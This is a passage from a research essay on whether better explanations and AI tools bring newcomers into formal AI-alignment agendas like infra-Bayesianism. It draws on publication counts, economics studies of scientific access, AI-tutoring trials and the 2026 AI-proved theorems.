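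Fifteen of the sixteen new authors in 2026 wrote one paper together, so that change is also less dramatic than it looks. Counted by papers, outsiders produced one new result without a founder in 2026, compared with at least three in 2023. The SPAR authors have so far contributed code and experiments, and it is too early to tell whether any of them will prove anything or stay with the agenda.

### Why singular learning theory has more people

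Singular learning theory is at least as hard to learn as infra-Bayesianism, yet more alignment researchers seem to work with it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of three full-time researchers work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism. It estimates 10 to 50 for research on how networks develop during training, where it places Timaeus and singular learning theory. It counts six outputs in the first category and 14 in the second.

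These figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and the larger category includes people who study training without using Watanabe's theory. Only five of its listed papers mention singularities, learning coefficients or the theory itself in their titles. But Arb Research also names Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet under a separate category on how training data influence a model, so some of their field's work is elsewhere in the review. The outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda include a link to the LessWrong index and one of Gelb's posts. The other named items are the three new results from 2025 already in the count above, which suggests that the count hasn't missed much from that year.

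The five singular learning theory papers with recognisable titles have five different first authors, and Murfet is a named author of two of them. The three infra-Bayesian results from 2025 each have a different first author too, but these are the two founders and Kosoy's spouse. Singular learning theory seems to depend less on the people who brought it into alignment than infra-Bayesianism does.

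Better explanations may be part of the reason. In 2023, alignment researchers had Liam Carroll's written introduction to singular learning theory and recorded lectures from a summit that year. Timaeus started a few months later. Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism came two years after Carroll's. Carroll is also the first author of one of the 2025 papers in the review. Like Malyasova, he both explained a theory and contributed to it, but he had studied it at university before he wrote for alignment researchers, so his explanation may show only that he already knew the subject.

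The chance to experiment on real networks probably matters more, because it lets people contribute without proving a theorem. The history of infra-Bayesianism supports this. For almost six years, newcomers had to do mathematics to contribute, and about one a year succeeded. The first project that offered programming work brought in fourteen at once. Gelb's sequence and the SPAR programme were also available by then and may account for some of the increase, but no earlier explanation had brought in newcomers nearly as fast.

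Having an experimental side also changes the work that newcomers to a research agenda do. Many who join singular learning theory work on measurement and training, and perhaps very few can extend Watanabe's theorems. If the learning-theoretic agenda mainly needs more people who can prove things, fourteen programmers help it less than one more researcher like Pathak. Programmers can still show where the theory is impractical, as the trap experiment did by measuring how much is lost through caution.

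Funding is harder to assess. Arb Research lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter of both fields. The learning-theoretic agenda is also funded by the British research agency ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, so major funders have not ignored it. Yet Kosoy once tried to raise money for a third researcher and got none, and cancelled a mentorship programme for lack of funds. The review gives no amounts, and funders may pay for more people in a field because more have already joined it.

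Singular learning theory also started with an academic literature. Watanabe had developed it over many years and written textbooks before anyone applied it to alignment, so a statistician could learn it without visiting LessWrong. Related academic work also existed for infra-Bayesianism. Philosophers and statisticians had studied credal sets since the 1970s, economists had axioms for worst-case choice by 1989, and engineers had worked on robust decision processes since at least 2005. But the 2020 posts introduced so much new vocabulary that a specialist in any of these subjects would have struggled to recognise the connection.

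The recent papers use terms that learning theorists already know. Kosoy and Pathak write about credal sets and robust bandits, compare their setting with half a dozen established ones, and never use the word "infra-Bayesian" in their main argument. A learning theorist with ordinary training can read the paper and find its open problems at the end. The new terminology may make the work easier for such a reader to learn than any introduction for beginners would, because most of the background comes from their own field.

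## Evidence from other sciences

Nobody has run a controlled test of how exposition affects alignment research. The publication record of infra-Bayesianism shows what followed each wave of explanations, but not what would have happened without them. Economists have made that comparison in chemistry and mathematics, studying what happens when existing work becomes cheaper to obtain, when someone summarises it, and when a field suddenly gains knowledge and people. If the research-debt argument is right, better exposition should bring more entrants, more new authors and faster results, but no single study measures all three.

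### Cheaper books with the same text

From 1942 the United States government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers bid for licences to reprint German science books. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, studied the effect on 334 books in chemistry and mathematics. Prices fell by 25% on average. Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry dropped from $2,000 to $400 a set, and its American publisher sold more than 600 sets. The publishers copied the German text exactly, and most American scientists could still read German. Because the reprints lowered the price without changing the explanations, the program tests the effect of access alone.

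English-language publications cited the average book 0.26 times a year before the program and 0.57 times a year afterwards, a rise of 118%. Citations by authors writing in other languages, who benefited less from American reprints, rose by 30%. Some of that gap could reflect the growth of American science after the war, so Biasi and Moser also looked at similar Swiss books, which Americans couldn't reprint because Switzerland was neutral. Using both comparisons, they estimated that the program added about 0.2 English-language citations per book per year, or 67% of the earlier average. This may overstate the effect on a book picked at random, since publishers chose which titles to reprint.

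Mathematicians responded much more than chemists. English-language citations to the mathematics books rose from about 0.2 per book per year before the war to 1.9 in 1956, while those to the chemistry books rose from 0.24 to 0.47. Biasi and Moser attribute the difference to chemists' need for laboratories, which a cheap book doesn't provide. Formal alignment resembles mathematics in needing no laboratory, but newcomers to infra-Bayesianism have nearly always needed a mentor. A shortage of mentors could limit the benefit of a good text, just as a shortage of laboratories did for chemists.

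The reprints reached places that the originals had not. By 1956 the universities of Oregon and Virginia held many of them, while the Swiss books were still mostly at Yale and one research library in Chicago. In the published article, Biasi and Moser (2021) kept the explanation that cheaper books let scientists at less wealthy institutions build on work they couldn't use before.

Biasi and Moser also have a rough measure of new entrants. After the program, universities within 25 miles of a reprinted book produced 2.2 times more mathematics PhDs a year than universities further away, although the two groups had followed similar trends before. This is weaker evidence than the citations. In a related comparison, 87 of 101 locations were within 25 miles of a reprint, leaving only 14 to compare them with, and a library may have bought the books because its mathematics department was about to grow.

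The effect was also slow. The gap in citations became clear in 1947, five years after the program began. Among the 127 reprints at Stanford that still have lending slips, first loans peaked around 1955. The war must have caused part of the delay.

Almost everything written about infra-Bayesianism is free online, but it takes time to learn. In Biasi and Moser's model, a scientist builds on earlier work if the expected payoff exceeds the cost of access, and hours of study could take the place of dollars. By this measure, the savings from exposition look large. A 25% discount on the average reprint was worth about $10, or some $325 in 2016 money, while an introduction that saves a reader 100 hours is worth $2,500 at the $25 an hour that Dovetail paid its fellows.

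The analogy is imperfect because a library can buy a book once for all its readers, but each reader has to spend the time to learn what's in it. Most people who borrowed these books also had the training to use them, while many people who open a post on infra-Bayesianism don't.

### Writing a summary where none existed

In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested something closer to exposition in a randomised experiment. They searched university syllabuses for graduate chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover and paid PhD students $100 for each new article. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half of the 43 articles and held back the rest. Each article was about 240 words long, with two or three academic references. The uploaded articles, or the pages that Wikipedia's editors merged them into, averaged 4,400 views a month.

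To find out whether chemists had picked anything up from the articles, Thompson and Hanley compared their wording with that of papers in 50 leading journals. They used cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Suppose an article uses "acid" three times and "ring" four times, and a paper uses them four times and three times. Their similarity is

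$$\frac{3\times 4 + 4\times 3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+3^2}} = \frac{24}{25} = 96\%.$$

Texts with no words in common score zero. The real calculation covers a large vocabulary and gives more weight to rare words, so most pairs score very low, and the average here was about 1.5%.

Thompson and Hanley compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from three to nine months after it. Similarity to the held-back articles fell by 0.026 percentage points, because chemists had moved on to other subjects. Similarity to the uploaded articles rose by about 0.007 points. The effect of uploading an article was therefore 0.033 points, or roughly 2% of the average similarity. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent, assuming that the whole effect fell on the 4% of papers most similar to the article and scaling up from one publisher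 to the whole market.

The wording changed most in the introductions of papers. In the methods sections, the effect was less than half as large and barely significant. The articles seem to have influenced how chemists described their work more than how they did it, though few changes to experiments that were already planned would show up within nine months.

Papers cited in the uploaded articles also received 91% more citations than papers cited in the held-back ones, but that comparison covers only 107 references, and one of the three statistical models showed no significant difference. A rise in citations also doesn't show that anyone understood the work better. Thompson and Hanley describe a study of a 1978 strike at the *New York Times*, when its journalists wrote stories about medical papers but couldn't publish them. In that study, a published story raised a paper's citations by 73%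 in the first year. A newspaper story hardly makes a medical paper easier for doctors to follow, so this increase must have come mostly from awareness of the paper.

Some of Thompson and Hanley's findings changed between drafts. An early version put Wikipedia's influence at one in every 300 words of related papers, and another draft put it at one in 830. In the early version the gains were largest among scientists with the least access to journals, but in the later one the effect is strongest in the richest fifth of countries and undetectable in the poorest 40%. People in the poorest countries may use Wikipedia less, or they may lack access to the journal articles that a Wikipedia page points to. If the second explanation is right, a summary helps most when readers can go on to the full work. Someone who finishes a short introduction to infra-Bayesianism may still have to read the posts from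 2020.

The experiment compared having a short summary with having no article, so it can't show whether a good explanation does more than a mediocre one. It also measured what working chemists wrote, which provides little evidence about whether anyone entered the field.

### Thurston's two fields

The best-known evidence on the quality of explanation is the testimony of one mathematician, William Thurston. His *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) compares two fields in which he had proved major theorems. The first was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into sheets, like the pages of a closed book. He proved important results there very quickly as a young man. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to stay out of it, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field".

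Thurston blamed the way he had written up his results, and didn't think he had used up the good problems. His papers relied on background that he had absorbed from a small circle of people and that most readers lacked, so the proofs were hard to learn. He had also assumed that mathematicians mainly wanted answers. He came to think that they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to get credit for.

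Thurston changed his approach when he moved to hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. He had discovered that this geometry describes many three-dimensional spaces, and he could prove it for a large class of them. He spent most of his effort teaching people how he thought about the subject rather than rushing out every proof. He lectured, worked with students and wrote notes that went out to more than a thousand people. Others found their own proofs of his main theorem, some of which introduced useful ideas, and the field grew.

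Thurston began explaining more and leaving more theorems for other people to prove, so his case alone doesn't show which change mattered. Infra-Bayesianism had unclaimed problems from the start, but few people came to work on them, which suggests that leaving problems for others isn't enough when hardly anyone can learn the theory.

Thurston's account also calls for caution because he chose both examples himself and was more famous by the time of the second. Mathematicians already agreed that three-dimensional spaces were worth studying, whereas many alignment researchers still need persuading that infra-Bayesianism is. Even so, his account resembles the situation of a small agenda more closely than the economists' studies do, because it concerns difficult proofs, a small group of experts and a founder who had to decide how to spend his time.

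Thurston's remedy also relied heavily on personal contact. He observed that one specialist can explain an idea to another in minutes, while a lecture on it takes an hour and a reader may need days to get it from a paper. This may partly explain why most of the theorists who joined infra-Bayesianism had direct contact with Kosoy.

A few of the books reprinted during the war were by émigrés to the United States, including Richard Courant and John von Neumann. These books gained more citations than the other reprints, and more than books by other émigrés that were not reprinted. Biasi and Moser take this as a sign that cheap books and expert people reinforce each other. With so few books, however, the quality of the authors could also explain the difference.

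Readers switch to an easier version of a text when one exists. *Methoden der Mathematischen Physik*, by Courant and David Hilbert, received 243 English-language citations up to 1970, more than any other reprint. Citations to it declined once an English translation came out, and by 2016 the translation had more than 16,000. Science grew a great deal in the meantime, so these figures can't show how much the translation added.

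### More to learn and more people

Good explanations reduce the time it takes to reach the frontier of a field, but new results increase it. Benjamin Jones (2009) called this increase the burden of knowledge, and argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study for longer, specialise more narrowly or rely more on colleagues. His long-run data fit the argument. Over time, inventors have become older at their first invention and less likely to switch fields, and patents list more inventors. Nobel laureates have also become older when they do their prize-winning work.

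Other changes could have produced the same trends. Communication has become cheaper, laboratory equipment has become more expensive, and researchers have become more willing to list helpers as authors. Equipment cannot be the main cause in mathematics, where the share of papers written by teams still rose from 19% to 57% over the second half of the twentieth century.

In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) separated the burden of knowledge from these other causes. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation and were far ahead in some subfields but not in others. Their results reached the rest of the world rather suddenly after 1990. Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields where the Soviet contribution was largest with the three where it was smallest, leaving out every paper with a Soviet author.

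| Average authors per paper | 1970–1990 | After 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields with most Soviet work | 1.34 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| Subfields with least Soviet work | 1.26 | 1.55 | 0.29 |

The difference between the two increases is 0.15, or about one extra author for every seven papers. In a fuller statistical comparison, the effect is 8%. Mathematicians in the first group also began to cite Soviet work more and to specialise more. Their number of topics per author over five years fell by 7% relative to the second group. The pattern also held in Japanese journals. Few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition from immigrants is unlikely to explain all of it. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), the published version, reports the same main result.

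The effect took about eight years to become statistically significant, and it lost significance when Agrawal and colleagues used a ranking of all 33 subfields instead of comparing groups at the two ends. It concerns how mathematicians organised their work and does not show that they solved problems faster.

One anecdote shows how Soviet mathematics reached an American researcher. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. The Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin then told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Translations of some Soviet journals had been available all along, but Diaconis learned about this work by asking someone.

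Newcomers to infra-Bayesianism have responded much as one would expect from Jones's argument. All the new authors in 2026 wrote with others, so none had to master the whole theory alone. The findings on Soviet mathematics suggest that coauthoring is a normal way for mathematicians to cope when there is too much to learn, and that counting only solo authors would miss much of the benefit of bringing in newcomers.

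The same event also provides evidence about what happens when the number of researchers rises. Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1992, already trained and with results that were new to their colleagues there. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with theirs became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The immigrants' work made up for the loss, but there was no evidence that it greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

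The number of people a programme brings in can overstate its success, because newcomers may displace others. The Soviet mathematicians had already learned the mathematics when they arrived, yet they partly displaced other people, probably because jobs and journal space were limited. Formal alignment has similarly limited money for salaries. If ten more people had been able to prove regret bounds when Kosoy was trying to fund a third researcher, her group could not have hired them. The evidence on displacement is less relevant to problems that nobody is working on, and a small agenda has many of those.

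### How much carries over to a handful of researchers

Thompson and Hanley estimate that a Wikipedia article spreads knowledge about 120 times more cheaply than grant money spent on dissemination. They multiply the 250 papers an article influences by the 2.2% shift in wording to get about 5.6 papers' worth of influence for $100, or $18 each. The equivalent figure for grant money is $2,200. This estimate depends on the size of the field. Their sample included 326,000 chemistry papers published after 2000, whereas infra-Bayesianism has produced about three new results a year.

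If the same $100 article could influence only three papers, it would produce the equivalent of 0.067 papers, at about $1,500 per paper, and nearly all of the advantage would be gone. An introduction to infra-Bayesianism would probably change those papers by much more than 2%, but it would also cost much more than $100. The return in chemistry is very large because the audience is large, and a small agenda can't reach that many readers.

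In November 2015 Thompson and Hanley ran a second round of the experiment, randomising 45 articles on econometrics, the statistical side of economics. The uploaded articles drew only about 100 views a month, under 3% of the chemistry figure, but the average shift was 0.022 points, two-thirds as large as in chemistry. The few people who look up "two-step M-estimators" may mostly be the ones who write papers about them, in which case each reader in a small audience might matter more. But the result is too weak a basis for optimism about small fields, because Thompson and Hanley thought the round had too few views to give reliable results, and the shift was less than 1% of the average similarity in econometrics.

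People can cope with a heavy burden of knowledge by dividing it up, but each then needs colleagues who have learned the other parts. Small fields may lack those colleagues, a problem that large fields mostly avoid. Jones has argued that economies with few such colleagues can remain unspecialised, because specialising isn't worthwhile unless others do it too. Suppose two mathematicians are each considering an agenda that takes six months to learn. Working together would be worth ten months of other work to each, and working alone would be worth four. Both gain if both learn it, but either would lose two months by being the only one, so each may sensibly wait for the other.

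Jones proposes subsidising training in one concentrated area until there are enough specialists for the incentive to sustain itself. For a formal agenda, this favours admitting several fellows at once over one a year. It also means that an introduction could fail to attract people one by one and still work well for a group that has agreed to learn the theory together.

The studies from other sciences cover knowledge that people already wanted. Around 1940, the United States was spending $1.5 million a year on foreign books and journals, and the president of the American Library Association told the Secretary of State that scholars couldn't do without German work, so there was already demand when prices fell. A few readers, such as Demski, have wanted to learn infra-Bayesianism, but others doubted its value. None of the studies covers a subject whose value was disputed, so they probably overstate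 how many people a good introduction to such a subject would attract.

The German books also had time to have an effect. Many were the first to summarise a new field, and they were still gaining extra citations in 1969 and 1970, almost three decades after the reprints began. Infra-Bayesianism has no settled textbook, and its main terms have already changed. If an explanation takes as long to show results as the reprints did, nobody could properly judge Gelb's 2025 introduction before about 2030, and a newer one may have replaced it by then.

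Alignment researchers could apply Thompson and Hanley's design to single results, though there are too few whole agendas to randomise. They could list 40 theorems that lack a good explanation, commission an explanation of each, publish a random half of the explanations and hold back the rest for two or three years. At the rate of Kwa's piece for Wentworth, the explanations would take about 120 days of writing and $20,000. The test would compare the share of theorems in each group that someone other than the original author later uses in new work. With 20 theorems in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50%, but would probably miss a rise from 10% to 30%.

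## Whether AI systems lower the cost of entry

An AI model could draft an explanation of each of those 40 theorems in minutes and then answer questions about it. Early readers of infra-Bayesianism could get such answers only from Kosoy or Appel. Models can also find proofs, and the proof checker Lean can confirm that every step follows. AI might make the mathematics of a formal agenda easier to learn, or let people contribute without learning it.

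Several randomised trials have measured how much people learn with AI. It is harder to test whether they still need to learn. The best evidence on this comes from theoretical computer science, where AI models proved a series of major theorems in the autumn of 2026.

### Learning with an AI tutor

The largest gains come from a physics course at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with lessons in which students work on problems together while the lecturer gives feedback. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, describes 194 students who had two lessons, one in each format. They learned more with the tutor, and in less time. In a later talk, Miller and Kestin described the gains as "approaching a standard deviation". A full standard deviation would move an average student from the 50th percentile of the class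 to about the 84th.

According to the broadcaster KQED, the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin had supplied it with the feedback he planned to give in class. The trial therefore tested an expert teacher's material, delivered by AI in one lesson per student, and provides little evidence about ordinary chatbots.

An ordinary chatbot harmed students' learning in a trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*). Another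 group used a version that gave hints and withheld answers. They solved 127% more practice problems, but did about as well on the test as students who had never used AI. Someone who finishes the infra-Bayesian problem sheet with a chatbot's help could likewise overestimate how much they have learned.

The broadest university trial is more encouraging. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own courses in statistics, optimisation and other applied subjects. They randomly assigned classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start using the tools at once or a term later, and compared exam scores with those from earlier years. On exams without AI, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did. A gain of that size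 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile, but the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.5 standard deviations. Li and colleagues couldn't tell which tools had worked, but most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

Only one of these trials was about writing proofs, the skill that newcomers to a formal agenda take longest to learn. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) gave 155 students in a discrete mathematics course access to an AI tutor, half after the first midterm and half after the second. While only one group had the tutor, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher than the other group's. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, that group scored 2.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to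 chance.

The tutor had a chatbot and a separate tool that commented on proofs students had already written. Chen and colleagues found that students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. They found no such link for the proof-review tool. They point out that struggling students may have turned to the chatbot more. The chatbot never gave away a full answer in the 80 conversations they checked, although some students kept pressing for one.

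These results are most relevant to background theory, which universities already teach and AI models have plenty of material on. The chatbots that Bastani and Chen tested were also much weaker than current ones. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes as a tutor, but it could also do more of the student's thinking.

No one seems to have tested an AI tutor on the notation and results of a formal alignment agenda. The successful tutors relied on instructors who knew their courses well. For infra-Bayesianism, someone could now build a tutor from Gelb's introduction and Kosoy's lectures. One built only from the 2020 posts would have taught obsolete notation, so a good introduction may become more valuable when learners use AI. A trial of such a tutor would need fewer than 20 learners in each group to detect an effect as large as Harvard's. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would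 take about 175 in each group, far more learners than infra-Bayesianism has ever attracted.

AI can also help a reader with a single difficult step, as Kosoy and Appel helped Shimi. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) writes that when he got stuck, he used to ask a paper's authors as a last resort, and that people can now ask AI. But he recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985 and finding that he "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote their own proof of it. A reader who uses AI to get past every difficult step could likewise follow a proof without understanding the result.

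### When proofs arrive before explanations

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero, so that each extra variable multiplies the work by at least a fixed factor. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

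$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the proof with weaker bounds, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. About a month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces a statement in which they credit themselves with the main ideas but say they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem. By the time their proof appeared, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had published a rough outline in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

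Few results get this much attention. On 6 October OpenAI released 712 papers at once, and Fortnow mentions complaints about how badly they were written. If each paper took as long to explain as Kwa needed for Wentworth's short argument, one writer would need more than eight years to explain them all. Anthropic's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), appears in an online repository with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

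AI can increase research debt, a field's backlog of unexplained results, even if it also helps people explain them. Suppose researchers in a field prove 20 theorems a year and explain 10 of them, so the backlog grows by 10 a year. If AI raises the number proved to 100 and the number explained to 20, the backlog grows by 80 a year.

In some projects, people already mostly check and explain ideas that AI generated. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the size of the network. Whether this was possible without random choices had been an open question for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to verify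 the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it. Other researchers built on the result before the end of the month in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites it and also acknowledges AI help with proofs and exposition.

*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) concerns the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network. The author had already proved that about n^{3/2} measurements are enough to certify the answer for networks where every pair of points has a link, and GPT-6 Astra extended the proof to all networks. For another part of the paper, the author asked the model to try adapting an earlier algorithm after a colleague mentioned that this algorithm of his might carry over. These suggestions came from people who knew the subject, and a newcomer might not have known what to ask for.

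AI models can write explanations too. Willison (2026) reports that when OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer of 2026, it included a document in which a model reconstructed how each proof had come together. Fortnow thinks Claude writes proofs up better than the OpenAI model that found many of them. But a proof checker doesn't test whether a reader will understand a proof. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea, and accepts that there will never be an equivalent of Lean for checking them. Sanderson makes popular videos about mathematics, and he acknowledges that the proposal favors his own kind of work. Distill's editors came to doubt that a lack of recognition was what held explainers back, but Distill was competing with the prestige of new results, which may fall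 as proofs become easier to produce.

Understanding also limits how fast people can work with AI. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive with AI, although AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. A 50% gain is what would result if AI eliminated a third of the working time and left the rest unchanged. The remaining work includes choosing theorems and reorganising arguments until they are clear.

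### AI in the formal agendas

There is little direct evidence from formal alignment. In March 2026 someone asked on LessWrong, in *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, whether AI models could find new insights and explain them to skilled people. One researcher answered in *AI for agent foundations etc* that he and a colleague tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were best at finding known facts, and occasionally completed a dense but conceptually simple proof. They were "almost always useless" on anything novel. He wrote this before the autumn's results, and models have since produced many ideas that experts regard as new. No one in agent foundations seems to have published an updated assessment.

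The most ambitious project so far concerns singular learning theory. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution, an AI safety startup, used AI agents to formalise Watanabe's main tool, the resolution of singularities, in Lean. A researcher worked with agents on a short plan for people to read and a 112-page plan that broke the proof into small steps. An agent then directed other agents to carry out the proof. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week. The estimated cost was $135,000, about a third of what Kosoy's group of two had spent in a year. Resolution has since used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

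The library mainly helps AI agents, which can now build on the theorem and have Lean check the result. It changes less for newcomers, who could already cite the theorem without studying its proof. Many people who measure learning coefficients know little about the proof. The library could therefore speed up the agenda without bringing in new researchers.

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a formal work by a MATS fellow, studies agents that reach bad outcomes in games against their own future selves. The fellow says that the mathematics was "developed with substantial AI assistance", but also had a mentor, Richard Ngo. Kosoy and Pathak had some help from AI models on their 2026 paper too, but both could already do research mathematics. Strong models were widely available when the number of new infra-Bayesian authors jumped that year, so AI may have contributed to the increase,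 as may Gelb's introduction and the SPAR programme.

The person who asked the question in March also had the impression that many people thought theoretical work was too slow to matter before very capable AI arrives. If they are right, a newcomer has little reason to spend two years preparing. That objection is weaker if AI shortens the preparation or speeds up the research that follows.

### Which knowledge still matters

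A newcomer may now need much less skill at finding proofs. Someone who can state a regret bound precisely can ask a model to prove it and have Lean check the proof. A current model could probably find an argument like Malyasova's key step, which restricts the problem to populations with a fixed age profile. So a good philosopher or programmer who would have failed Kosoy's entrance test might be able to contribute to her agenda.

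In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) accepts much of this but still expects a need for more trained people. He sees no reason for humans to repeat work, including proofs, that AI does more reliably. But a theorem holds only within a model, and someone has to judge whether the model fits the world. For example, if an AI designed a fusion plant that worked on unfamiliar principles, he wouldn't want anyone to build it until communities of people understood why it was safe.

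Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an example from alignment. Lean could have certified every theorem in it without revealing that an agent would accept a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because the fault was an omission in the definitions.

It is less clear that people must be able to prove theorems to notice such faults. Anyone can see what is wrong with the ice cream bargain once someone points it out. Matolcsi struggled to calculate even a toy example, but a newcomer could ask a current AI model for a dozen consequences of a definition in an afternoon. AI might therefore help people judge an agenda as well as add to it. But Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, and that reading this way forced him to understand several famous results. Readers have less reason to work that hard on a proof that Lean has already checked.

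People could also leave judging definitions to AI. Sahai calls that a serious position but doesn't want major decisions to rest on reasons that no human community understands. In alignment, people would also be trusting an AI system to decide what makes AI systems safe before they knew whether that system was safe.

The hardest knowledge to replace therefore seems to be knowledge of an agenda's definitions and of which problems matter. A report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026), likewise lists identifying promising questions and assessing AI-generated results among the work that will remain essential for people to do. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to their field, rather than only ask what will happen to it.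 When AI can easily produce proofs, newcomers have less need for courses in functional analysis and more use for good introductions, which can save them a lot of time in learning definitions.

AI may also remove the small theorems that newcomers have trained on. Mentors have given fellows problems that were within reach and worth solving, such as Malyasova's, and these are now the easiest problems to hand to a model. A fellow who uses a model this way can publish a new result after learning very little. The number of new authors will then be a less reliable measure of whether people have learned an agenda. Mentors could instead give fellows several definitions of a safe agent, some with a known flaw such as the monotonicity principle, and ask them to find the flaws.
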